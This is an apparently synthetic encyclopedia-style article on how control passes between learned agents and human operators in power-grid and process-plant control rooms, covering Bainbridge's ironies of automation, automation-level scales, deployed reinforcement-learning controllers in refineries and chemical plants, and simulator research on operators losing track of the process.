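# Handover of control between learned agents and human operators in control rooms

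## What a handover of control is and what it needs

A handover of control is the transfer of control over a power grid or an industrial plant between an automatic system and a human operator, in either direction. Companies run grids, refineries, chemical plants and nuclear plants from control rooms, where for decades automatic controllers have done much of the second-by-second work and operators have switched them on and off. Learned agents are newer controllers or advisers that engineers train on data or in a simulator, whereas older controllers follow rules that people wrote. Some learned agents recommend actions to operators, and in some plants they move the valves themselves. The takeover, in which the operator takes control from the agent, is the most important handover for safety because it often comes when something has already gone wrong.

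### A shift in a grid control room

A transmission operator is the company that runs a region's high-voltage lines and substations. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes the control room of a mid-sized transmission operator. A lead operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor sit before a wall-sized diagram of the network, and their desk screens draw on thousands of field measurements that arrive every few seconds. *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017), a guideline from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, recommends that control-room staff track frequency, voltages, line flows, generators and their reserves, planned outages, the weather, and whether their own software is working. It divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the state of the system,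 comprehending what it means and projecting where it is heading.

Operators spend much of their monitoring on failures that have not happened. Every five minutes or so, software removes each important line, transformer and generator in turn from a model of the grid and calculates what the rest would have to carry. One run for the western North American grid covers more than 9,000 such cases. Anderson and colleagues give an example from a synthetic grid model. Three parallel lines join two substations; one is out of service and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit. An operator can see without software that if either line fails, the other must carry about 140% of its limit, will trip as well, and may start a cascade. The software calculates the load as 134.8%. The operator acts before either line fails.

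Operators first try the free remedies, which are switching equipment that raises or lowers voltage, changing the voltage targets of generators, and taking lines in or out of service. They then try remedies that cost money, such as moving production from one power station to another. As a last resort, they shed load, which means cutting customers off. When flows pass a limit whose breach could bring down a whole region, operators have 15 minutes to bring them back within it. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) reports that staff at the French transmission operator RTE search for remedies mostly by hand and test them in simulation. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power station can take hours, so operators have to make some decisions well before a problem occurs.

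Some fast control tasks run automatically, without the operators. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of power stations, and ISO New England's *What We Do* describes small corrections every few seconds to hold the frequency close to 60 hertz. Protective relays automatically disconnect overloaded or short-circuited equipment. Little is automated above this level, where people make most control decisions and carry out many of them by telephone with field crews. At PJM, a large US grid operator, control room staff spend eight weeks a year training, including for emergencies, according to *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026).

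### A shift in a process control room

In a refinery or chemical plant the automation reaches further up. The console operator watches the temperatures, pressures, levels and flows of one or more units and talks by radio to colleagues outside among the pipes. This operator seldom positions a valve directly. Instead the operator enters a setpoint, a target value, and a feedback loop moves the valve until the measurement reaches it. The usual loop computes its output u from the error e, the gap between setpoint and measurement:

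u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The first term depends on the present error, the second on the error accumulated so far, and the third on how fast the error is changing. Engineers call this a PID controller and tune it by choosing the three constants.

The plant control system ties hundreds of these loops together, draws the screens, raises the alarms and runs fixed sequences such as a pump start. The operator can use it to change setpoints, cut the feed, or put a loop in manual and set the valve opening by hand. The safety system is separate, with its own sensors, logic and valves. When a pressure or temperature crosses a fixed limit, it trips, shutting off the steam or fuel whatever the control system or the operator is doing. A trip protects people and equipment, but it can stop production for days, and the safety system covers only the dangers its designers foresaw, so operators try to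 act before it trips.

How much is automated also depends on what the plant is doing. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation* that normal running and shutdown may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual. She also noted that operators who control by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. These operators are taking over from another person, while the plant is calm and they have a colleague to ask.

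### Learned agents, fixed control laws and decision support

A PID controller has three constants, and an engineer who knows them can predict which way the valve will move. A learned agent has a policy π, usually a neural network with thousands or millions of trained weights, that turns a list of measurements s into an action a = π(s). In reinforcement learning, engineers let the agent act in a simulator, reward good outcomes and adjust the weights until the rewards are high. The trained agent can coordinate many valves at once in ways that nobody would have programmed by hand.

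*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) names two drawbacks of learned policies in chemical plants. Each action carries no information about later actions, and the policy does not explicitly handle the limits of the process. Model predictive control, an established method, uses a model of the process to compute a whole sequence of moves that respects stated limits. An operator who takes over from a predictive controller can therefore look at the moves it had planned, while one who takes over from a learned policy may see only its latest move. The paper's remedy is to have the agent choose the settings of a conventional recipe and its PID loops, so that the structure stays readable.

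Decision support differs from both because it only recommends actions, and a human must still approve them or carry them out. The software may or may not be learned. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool in a transmission operator's control room that presents evidence for and against a range of options. When a tool gives a single recommendation, the human can only accept or reject it.

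### Handover, authority and responsibility

At any moment, each valve, setpoint or breaker follows commands from one source. A handover changes that source, either from the agent to the operator (a takeover) or from the operator back to the agent (a handback). Either can be partial, as when an operator takes the steam valve and leaves the rest to the agent. With decision support, the agent only recommends actions and the operator issues every command, so the source doesn't change. A takeover then means that the operator stops following the recommendations and decides alone.

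*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* sorts transitions of control in cars into six types by whether the change is required, who starts it, and who is in control afterwards. For control rooms, the first of these matters most. In a planned handover, such as one before maintenance, the operator chooses the timing and can study the plant beforehand. In a forced handover, a failed sensor or an unfamiliar process state determines the timing, and the operator starts with only what they already know.

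A handover should transfer authority, responsibility and ability together, but often does not. Authority is the right and the technical power to decide what the plant does next. Responsibility is the duty to see that this goes well and to answer for it if it does not. Ability covers skill, information and time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the three separately and applies them to air traffic control. Controllers there know traffic patterns and aircraft performance, may override or ignore the machine's recommendations at once, and are responsible for stepping in before an incident in their sector. The arrangement fails in a different way depending on which of the three is missing. An operator who must answer for a column but cannot disconnect its agent lacks authority. If the operator can disconnect the agent but has no idea what the column is doing,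 ability is missing, and this fault is harder to spot because a human is formally in charge.

### Degree of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles that people steer from a distance, and their report is the origin of a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between person and computer. In the wording that later became common, it runs roughly as follows:

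1. The human decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the human hears of it.
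10. It decides and acts with no regard to the human.

A single number can't adequately describe a machine's level of automation, because the machine may do nearly all the sensing and none of the deciding. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The software that tests thousands of grid failures every five minutes is highly automated in the first two stages and plays no part in the last two. An agent that moves valves is highly automated in all four. The degree of automation is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the machine does in total.

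For takeovers, the step from the second stage to the third matters most. An operator who still selects the actions keeps making decisions about the process, however much software prepares them. Once the software selects the actions, the operator monitors its decisions. The scale describes designs well but is less reliable for describing how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe the behavior of operators of complex systems.

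### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper explains why a high degree of automation makes takeovers harder. In her account, the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. The two main tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

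An operator who takes over needs manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may now be inexperienced again, and will also have trouble telling a fault in the plant from the effect of a clumsy correction. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people best retrieve what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

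The person taking over also needs to know what the process is doing now. An operator who controls by hand keeps an up-to-date set of predictions and intentions about the process, which some operators come in early to build. Someone who must suddenly take over from a machine lacks these, and has to act on minimal information or take time to look.

Bainbridge calls monitoring the computer "an impossible task" for the operator. Vigilance experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot watch a quiet display effectively for much more than half an hour. The company also installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, often in the very matters where human judgement was thought inadequate.

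The last premise is that a takeover usually comes when something is wrong with the process. The operator therefore needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average, but automation has had the opposite effect. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may therefore require the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge bases this argument on observation and other people's studies, not on an experiment of her own, and she says its strength depends on the plant. If shutting down is simple and cheap, a machine can do it and nobody needs to take over. If alarms are frequent, operators get practice through their normal work. The argument is strongest for processes that are expensive to stop and rarely go wrong, such as many refineries and any power grid.

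The designer of a fixed controller knew which cases its rules left out, but a learned agent cannot handle cases that were missing from its training data or simulator, and nobody may have a list of those. Bainbridge also held that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. A neural network that maps measurements directly to valve positions falls far short of this requirement.

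### What a successful takeover needs

For a handover to work, the operator must get a warning in time, know the state of the process, know who controls what, be ready to depart from the machine's advice, have the skill to take over, and receive control without upsetting the plant. If one of these conditions is missing, the handover can fail even when the other five are met.

A learned agent controls a distillation column that separates benzene from toluene. Feed enters halfway up. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, and vapour rich in benzene rises through a stack of perforated trays. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back to liquid, some of which returns down the column as reflux. The agent sets the steam and reflux flows. It learned to do this in a simulator where the feed was always between 40% and 60% benzene. At 2.10 one morning, somebody upstream switches tanks and the benzene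 content jumps to 75%. Benzene boils at a lower temperature than toluene, so the extra benzene cools the lower trays, and the agent adds steam, as it learned to do. But the trays can pass only so much vapour. Above that limit, the vapour stops the liquid from draining and the column floods, which ruins the separation. In this case the column will flood in 25 minutes, and ten minutes later high pressure will automatically shut off the steam.

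The warning has to come early enough in those 25 minutes for the operator to act. The time budget runs from the warning to the moment when human action can no longer help, and the agent can shorten it. Bainbridge observed that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. The added steam keeps the temperature nearly normal, so a temperature alarm may not sound until the column floods. An alarm on feed composition at 2.12 would leave 23 minutes. Failures that develop within seconds leave no such margin, and for these Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

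Suppose the alarm does sound at 2.12. The operator has spent two hours on another unit and must work out that the feed has changed, that the pressure drop across the trays is climbing, and that flooding is near. She can learn almost nothing from the temperature display, which she would normally look at first.

The operator puts the column's steam in manual. The agent still sets the reflux and keeps raising it to protect the purity at the top, which sends more liquid down onto trays that are close to flooding. She may not realize this if she believes she has disconnected the agent altogether. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, asks for displays that would prevent this misunderstanding. Under the standard, an automated system should keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent and output, and report any failure or degradation.

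The operator needs to cut the steam and the feed together, but the agent recommends even more steam. Its advice looks sensible because the lower trays are a little cool, and more steam has fixed that on every previous night. To reject it, she has to trust her own reading of the pressure drop over a system that has been right for months.

Judging how far to cut takes skill. If she cuts too hard, the liquid held on the trays falls to the bottom and benzene leaves with the toluene. The column takes many minutes to show the effect of a change, so an operator out of practice will correct again before the first correction has worked, and the column will start to oscillate.

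The switch itself can also do harm. The agent had the steam valve 70% open. If the manual control starts from the 45% entered last month, the valve drops by 25 points the instant the operator takes over, before she has decided anything. Control engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, which makes the new source begin at the old source's last output. If the switch happens at time t₀, then u_operator(t₀) = u_agent(t₀). When she hands control back, the agent should likewise start from wherever she has left the valves. A handback also needs a feed the agent has been trained on, so she should keep control of the column until the benzene falls back below 60%.

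## Learned agents in control rooms today

By late 2026, learned agents were moving valves in a few chemical plants, refineries and gas plants. The power-grid agents that companies have publicly described only give advice. Most accounts of these systems come from the firms that sell them, sometimes with an approving quotation from the customer. These accounts cover energy savings in detail but seldom mention operators taking over from the agents.

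### A distillation column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented agent runs at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese manufacturer of synthetic rubber. It controls two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, built it with a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP. The fullest account from the plant owner's side is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. It reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

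Before the agent was deployed, operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. PID loops and predictive control had not worked for this task, partly because rain or snow could change the air temperature suddenly. Sakura's team chose the task because it still took so much of the operators' attention, and left the loops that worked well unchanged.

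The agent gained control in stages. Yokogawa (2022), in a joint press release with JSR, which owned the plant at the time, lists the checks. Engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained the agent in it. They compared its choices with past operating data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. When the engineers could not easily explain the agent's behaviour, or saw no clear energy saving, they trained the agent again.

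For the next six months the agent was used as decision support, and operators typed the recommendations they accepted into the control system. According to a case sheet from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), operators judged from experience whether the recommended values were appropriate. Sakura said the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the agent. Operators also kept working the valves themselves while they learned what the agent usually did. By Bainbridge's account of how operators learn, this was good preparation for taking over from the agent.

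The agent then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Fixed rules limited what it could do. The plant's alarms stayed active, and so did its interlocks, which block dangerous actions or shut equipment down. Sakura reported no manual takeover and no product outside specification in those 840 hours. That is good evidence that the agent could run the column through five winter weeks. Because nobody had to take over, the trial did not test whether operators could have done so in an emergency.

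In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story that quotes the plant's staff, one employee recalls that operators called his mobile phone several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the agent. They were nervous because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. These operators were technically able to stop the agent but seem to have doubted that they were allowed to. They also had no quick way to tell whether an unusual valve movement was a fault or a good idea. The delay from a phone call may matter little on a calm day, but in an emergency it would use up part of the time budget.

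The staff also say they can simply stop the agent if things go wrong and return to normal operation through the plant control system. At this column, normal operation meant adjusting the valves by hand, because no conventional controller had managed the job, so an operator who stops the agent has to resume that manual work. One employee says in the same story that a human cannot operate two valves at the same time, but the agent can. The published accounts do not describe how operators stay in practice at a task the agent has done since 2022.

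ENEOS Materials formally adopted the agent in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023), in a joint release with the owner, reports that the agent had stayed stable for almost a year while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, and had used 40% less steam than manual control. Sakura reports that by 2026 it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems caused by the model.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the model changed after a shutdown. In its 2023 release, Yokogawa says the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The customer story says a new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different shutdowns. Operators who spent six months learning how an agent behaves need to know when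 a new version behaves differently. None of these accounts says how many times operators have stopped the agent since the 35-day test.

### Crude oil at Kawasaki, natural gas at Fadhili

ENEOS Corporation, a company in the same group, developed a different system with the Tokyo firm Preferred Networks and uses it at its Kawasaki refinery. After a two-day trial in 2021 and further tests, the system began continuous control of a butadiene unit in January 2023, according to a press release from Preferred Networks (2023). It adjusts nine valves there. A year later it took over a crude oil distillation unit, the first large processing step in a refinery. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) describes 13 valves that the system adjusts simultaneously, along with 930 sensors and 24 key factors. ENEOS's own page, *Automatic plant operation by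 Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, confirms that the system controls both units in regular operation.

Refineries switch between crude oils, which disturbs the crude unit much like the tank switch in the benzene example. Preferred Networks reports that the system keeps the unit stable through these changes. Staff know about a change of crude beforehand and could plan a handover around it, but the agent evidently stays in control.

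A second case sheet from FDMA describes the design that ENEOS and Preferred Networks planned. The system learns from past operating records and sends its settings straight to the plant, within a range that engineers have judged safe. When the process leaves the conditions the system was trained on, the system is meant to give the message "this is an unknown field". One of the design's quality targets is to limit how often the system mistakes unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones. In the benzene example, the message could have appeared as soon as the feed passed 60%, long before the column flooded. Neither company's announcements mention whether the running system has this message, how often it appears, or what the operator does next.

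The sheet also sets a target of almost no alarms from weather and similar disturbances. Meeting it would make the shift calmer, but it would also remove the frequent small interventions that, Bainbridge argues, keep operators in practice.

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several FKDPP agents together control a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. A liquid called an amine absorbs the gases, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the liquid. Yokogawa (2025) reports that engineers trained the agents in a simulator, checked them, connected them to the existing control system with its safety functions, and extended their control over the unit in three phases. Early results show 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use and "a significant decrease in operator manual intervention". The detailed evaluation was still under way at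 the time.

A decrease implies that operators still intervene sometimes, but Yokogawa gives no numbers and doesn't distinguish routine adjustments from takeovers. It also doesn't explain how an operator stops the agents or what controls the unit afterwards. The question is harder here than at Yokkaichi because there are several agents. If an operator disconnects one, the others may keep acting as if it were still there, or they may have to stop too. In the release, Aramco's senior vice president discusses efficiency and shareholder value but not this question.

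Yokogawa defines this kind of AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". Human takeover matters most in situations beyond that limit, but the company has not published what the limit is.

### Honeywell's trial at Borouge

Borouge makes plastics at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. In January 2026 the company announced that it had completed a proof of concept for autonomous operations in a live production environment with Honeywell, a US automation company. The announcement, *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), describes efficiency gains of up to 20% and a 20% cut in downtime as potential results. In June Honeywell (2026) introduced the product used in the trial, Experion Cognition, and its head of process automation said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production". According to the same release, Borouge would do further work to demonstrate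 the technology's potential and assess whether to extend it, so the trial was an early one and Ruwais did not yet have an autonomous control room.

Reports from Honeywell's user conference describe what the product can do, but not which functions Borouge switched on. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) lists several software agents. One looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted but still show plausible values. Another uses machine learning to find unusual patterns in the process, and a third follows fixed rules. A language model helps engineers turn written procedures into automated instructions, but it does not generate responses while the plant is running. The plant's experts check each response before operators can use it.

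Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the system can guide an operator through a response or carry out approved actions itself. For example, it can replace the value from a drifting sensor with one it calculates. According to a Honeywell director in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow*, users can pause the system, review its planned action, and allow or refuse it. Honeywell keeps the system separate from the basic control layer, so ordinary control loops should keep running when an operator pauses it. This gives the operator a better starting point for a takeover than the manual task at Yokkaichi.

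Two problems remain. An operator who takes over needs to know which readings come from instruments and which the software calculated, since calculations based on normal behaviour may be wrong when the process behaves abnormally. And because experts prepare the responses in advance, there is none for a fault that nobody foresaw, so the operator gets the hardest cases, as Bainbridge predicted.

Honeywell also says the product would let less experienced operators run plants as veterans do, and let each operator take on a wider range of responsibilities. Both would help a company whose experienced staff are retiring. But an operator taking over from the agent would then have less experience to draw on and more equipment to watch. The press release and the conference reports give no results for takeovers, from Borouge or anywhere else.

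### Agents that only advise

TotalEnergies has tested a Honeywell forecasting tool at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a delayed coker, a unit that breaks heavy oil residue into lighter products and solid coke. A drop in steam pressure can shut the unit down. The tool predicts such drops, and the operator decides what to do about them. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell and TotalEnergies pilot AI-assisted control room* reports that, in preliminary results, the tool forecast five events an average of 12 minutes before the alarm. Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* gives the target as 10 to 15 minutes.

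Twelve extra minutes is a lot when the operator would otherwise start responding only after an alarm. Honeywell later reported a lower figure, 5 to 10 minutes, across several pilots. Five events are too few to show how reliable the tool is, and Hydrocarbon Engineering didn't report the number of false warnings or missed events. The refinery's general manager was more careful than the vendor and said only that the tool "could contribute" to safer operations. If the tool fails, operators can still fall back on their ordinary alarms, provided they have not come to depend on the early warning.

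The California grid operator CAISO uses a set of agents to review planned outages. Owners of power stations and lines ask permission to take equipment out of service, and CAISO has to check that the grid can manage without it. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment from across most of the western United States. This account comes from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's summary of a conference panel. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the software company that built the agents, though a CAISO employee presented the results at the panel.

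Each night, one agent analyses more than 500 outage requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about procedures and cites its sources. A third monitors critical outages and raises an alert if conditions change. The reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and have final authority. None of the functions Khuhro describes involves switching equipment on the grid.

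The fallback is human review, which takes about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages and works only if CAISO has enough analysts. If the company cut their number because the agents were fast, a failure one night could leave more requests than the remaining analysts could check by morning. Khuhro reports no such cut. When the audience asked how to catch events that a model misses, the panel recommended comparing its output with that of classical methods and counted the human reviewer as a second line of defence. For that to work, reviewers must also look properly at requests that the agents have not flagged.

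TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has a tool called GridOptions that leaves the choice of remedy to the control room operator. If the tool is wrong, nothing has to be disconnected, but the control room operator needs another way to find a remedy in time, by searching and simulating as staff at RTE do.

Vendors are extending this kind of advice to more plants. In July, Emerson (2026), another automation company, announced five agents for power and water plants, including one for alarms and one for finding the causes of faults. It promises that operators "always retain command".

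### What utilities and operators report

Investigating a bad handover requires a record of what the agent measured, what it did and what the operator saw. Many companies may not have one. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, and the article's summary mentions AI being used to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, not to control equipment. An agent that moves valves would need a more detailed record, because operators might have to reconstruct its actions while the plant was still in trouble.

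Regulators are only beginning to find out how utilities use AI. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* that the New York Public Service Commission opened an inquiry on 17 September 2026. It gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, which reprints the article, lists the commission's concerns, including configuration errors, poor transparency and "functional brittleness". The last would cover an agent that works well until conditions leave its training range. The article mentions AI being used to predict outages, inspect equipment and analyse drone images of vegetation, but none of these uses involves controlling the grid. The commission does not yet have a complete inventory, so the public cases probably understate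 how many control rooms use learned agents.

Few published studies report operators' own views. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, sent a questionnaire to grid operators in the Nordic countries and received 15 responses. The operators reported that an increasingly volatile grid needs more active balancing and regarded automation as essential. They also worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because of earlier experience with outdated systems and too many tools.

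The survey covered only fifteen people, too few to represent the profession, and asked about attitudes to automation in general, not about actual takeovers. Its findings still differ in tone from the vendors' accounts, which mainly describe operators as having less work to do. The Nordic operators want the automation and expect working with it to be demanding.

### Which handovers already happen

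Operators have handed routine control to learned agents at Yokkaichi, Kawasaki and Fadhili, and the agents have kept it for months or years. Planned handovers must also happen around maintenance, since the Yokkaichi agent has been through several shutdowns and someone has to return control of the column to it after each one. Where agents only advise, operators can choose not to follow the advice, but none of the companies has published how often this happens.

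An operator can also stop an agent by choice. Yokkaichi's staff and Honeywell both describe ways to do this, but there is no public record of how such a stop went, how long it took or what state the plant was in afterwards.

The public record contains no case of a forced takeover, in which an agent that moves valves meets a situation it cannot handle and an operator has to take over within minutes. It also contains no case of an agent requesting a handover because it has left familiar conditions, though the Kawasaki design would make this possible. Agents that switch lines or redispatch power stations on their own exist in research on simulated grids, but no grid operator described here has given one control of a real network. Evidence about forced takeovers therefore has to come from older kinds of automation, simulators and other industries.

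## Losing track of the process while automation runs it

Researchers have studied takeovers from older automation mostly in simulators, and they disagree about how much operators lose track of the process while the automation runs it.

### What it means to be out of the loop

An operator is out of the loop when she has lost situation awareness because a machine has been doing the work. Boredom, distrust and lack of skill are different problems. A bored operator still knows the state of a column she adjusted five minutes ago, but even an alert one doesn't know it after two hours on another unit. The nervous operators at Yokkaichi distrusted their agent and may have watched its valve movements more closely because of it. Lack of skill takes much longer to fix than lost awareness. A veteran back from a break can catch up by reading the screens, but a newcomer can't control the column even if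 he knows every reading.

Andersson (2010) distinguishes between being out of the loop, losing skill and trusting the machine in *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems*, a study of control rooms that includes fieldwork with nuclear turbine operators. He describes being out of the loop as a gap between what the operator knows and what the control system is doing, and loss of skill as a gap between what the operator knows and what the job requires. Trust, in his account, depends on how well the machine's performance matches the operator's idea of it.

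Other researchers define being out of the loop less strictly. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, count lost skill as part of the problem. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), complain that readers cannot tell whether being out of the loop causes a loss of situation awareness, results from it or is the same thing. The distinction between lost skill and lost awareness matters in a plant because practice restores skill, whereas an operator with an outdated picture of the process needs time and good displays to update it.

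Endsley and Kiris list several ways automation could cause the problem. People may stop watching carefully or process information passively, and the machine may change the feedback they receive. The researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause.

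The benzene column shows how that shift could work. An operator who controls it by hand predicts the effect of each move, for example that a little more steam should warm the lower trays within minutes. If the feed has changed, the trays do not warm as she expected, and she looks for the reason. An operator who watches an agent makes no such predictions, so she has nothing to compare with the readings on the screen. The agent also removes feedback by holding the temperature steady, so her understanding of the column becomes outdated without her noticing.

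This explanation is plausible, but a navigation task is very different from running a distillation column. Finding low awareness and slow decisions together also does not prove that one caused the other.

### How researchers measure situation awareness

In the freeze-and-ask method, researchers stop the simulator at a moment the operator does not expect, blank the screens and ask questions. The best-known version is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). If they stopped the column simulation at 2.15, they might ask what the pressure drop is, why the agent is adding steam, and what will happen in the next 20 minutes. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

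The method tests what the operator knows at that moment, but it doesn't measure whether they know where to look. An operator who could have opened the right display in two seconds gets the same score as one who didn't know it mattered. The method also requires stopping the scenario, which interrupts the work and is impossible in a running refinery.

Researchers can avoid pausing the task by asking questions while the operator works with the screens on. They count a quick, correct answer as good awareness, even if she had to glance at a display. But a question about the pressure drop may send her to a display she had been neglecting. Answering also adds to her work, possibly at the worst time.

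Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect and don't interrupt the operator's work. They can capture effort and unease that other methods miss. But an operator who hasn't noticed that the feed changed has no reason to rate herself low. If she fills in the form after the scenario, she may already have learned what she missed.

Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme based in Norway, also tracked operators' eyes and scored whether each operator looked at the parts of the displays that experts thought important. In two studies, the correlation between these scores and a freeze-and-ask measure had a magnitude of about 0.5, so the two measures shared only about a quarter of their variation. They evidently capture different things, which makes it risky to base a conclusion on either alone.

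### The lumberjack effect

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 studies to see whether more automation makes people perform worse when it fails. To be included, a study had to compare different degrees of automation on the same task and measure how well people performed while the automation worked. It also had to measure their performance after an unexpected failure, their situation awareness before it, or both.

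A higher degree of automation improved routine performance and, less strongly, reduced workload. It also lowered situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. A plant can therefore do better on average with an agent but worse during the few hours a year when the agent fails. Average performance is a poor guide because those hours may include the ones in which a column floods or a grid collapses.

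The main weakness of the analysis is the kind of study it included. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues concede in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that few studies of real operators in complex settings existed at the time. Most participants were new to the task. Unlike a novice, a licensed operator has years of plant knowledge to fall back on when the automation stops. But the operator may also have seen the automation work for years, and so had more time to stop checking it.

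Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that situation awareness rose at some higher levels of automation in a simulated control task. When a machine does part of the work, the operator has more attention for the rest. In later experiments, this benefit disappeared when people had a second task, as console operators in charge of several units normally do.

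### Nuclear crews who did not lose track

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for the lumberjack effect in licensed crews using a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. They used data from a 2002 experiment at Halden that the original researchers had not designed for this purpose. The automation was a computerised procedure system, which is software that helps operators work through written procedures. Eight crews worked once by hand and once at each of three increasing degrees of automation.

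In every scenario, the crew first tested the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to notice and shut off the flow with a separate block valve. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then opened the relief system again, and an automatic reactor trip later did the same. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly, or the reactor would cool too fast and lose coolant.

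Jamieson and Skraaning found that automation had no effect on how the crews handled the stuck valve or on their workload. If the lumberjack effect held, the crews with the most automation should have handled the valve worst. Situation awareness scores rose with the degree of automation, which accounted for about 30% of their variation.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 talk by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes a 2009 Halden experiment in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power while operators helped it when something failed. Such automation is closer to a learned agent than a procedure aid is. The investigators searched awareness scores, performance data, video and interviews for moments when a crew had been out of the loop, and found 17 probable ones. After experts had examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline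 in performance had not occurred. The experiment did not compare different degrees of automation, so it cannot show whether less automation would have been better.

Their talk also questions the idea of a degree of automation. When they tried to rank six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment by degree of automation, they could produce almost any order, depending on whether they counted automatic actions, measured how long each ran, or counted how often operators stepped in. In a real plant the degree of automation changes with the task, and an experiment that varies one may also vary the other.

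### The reply, and which objections hold

Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the nuclear study. The most important is that the study tested a plant fault, while the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automated aid itself. A relief valve stuck open, but the procedure software did not break down or recommend a wrong step. A working aid may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more automation may help more.

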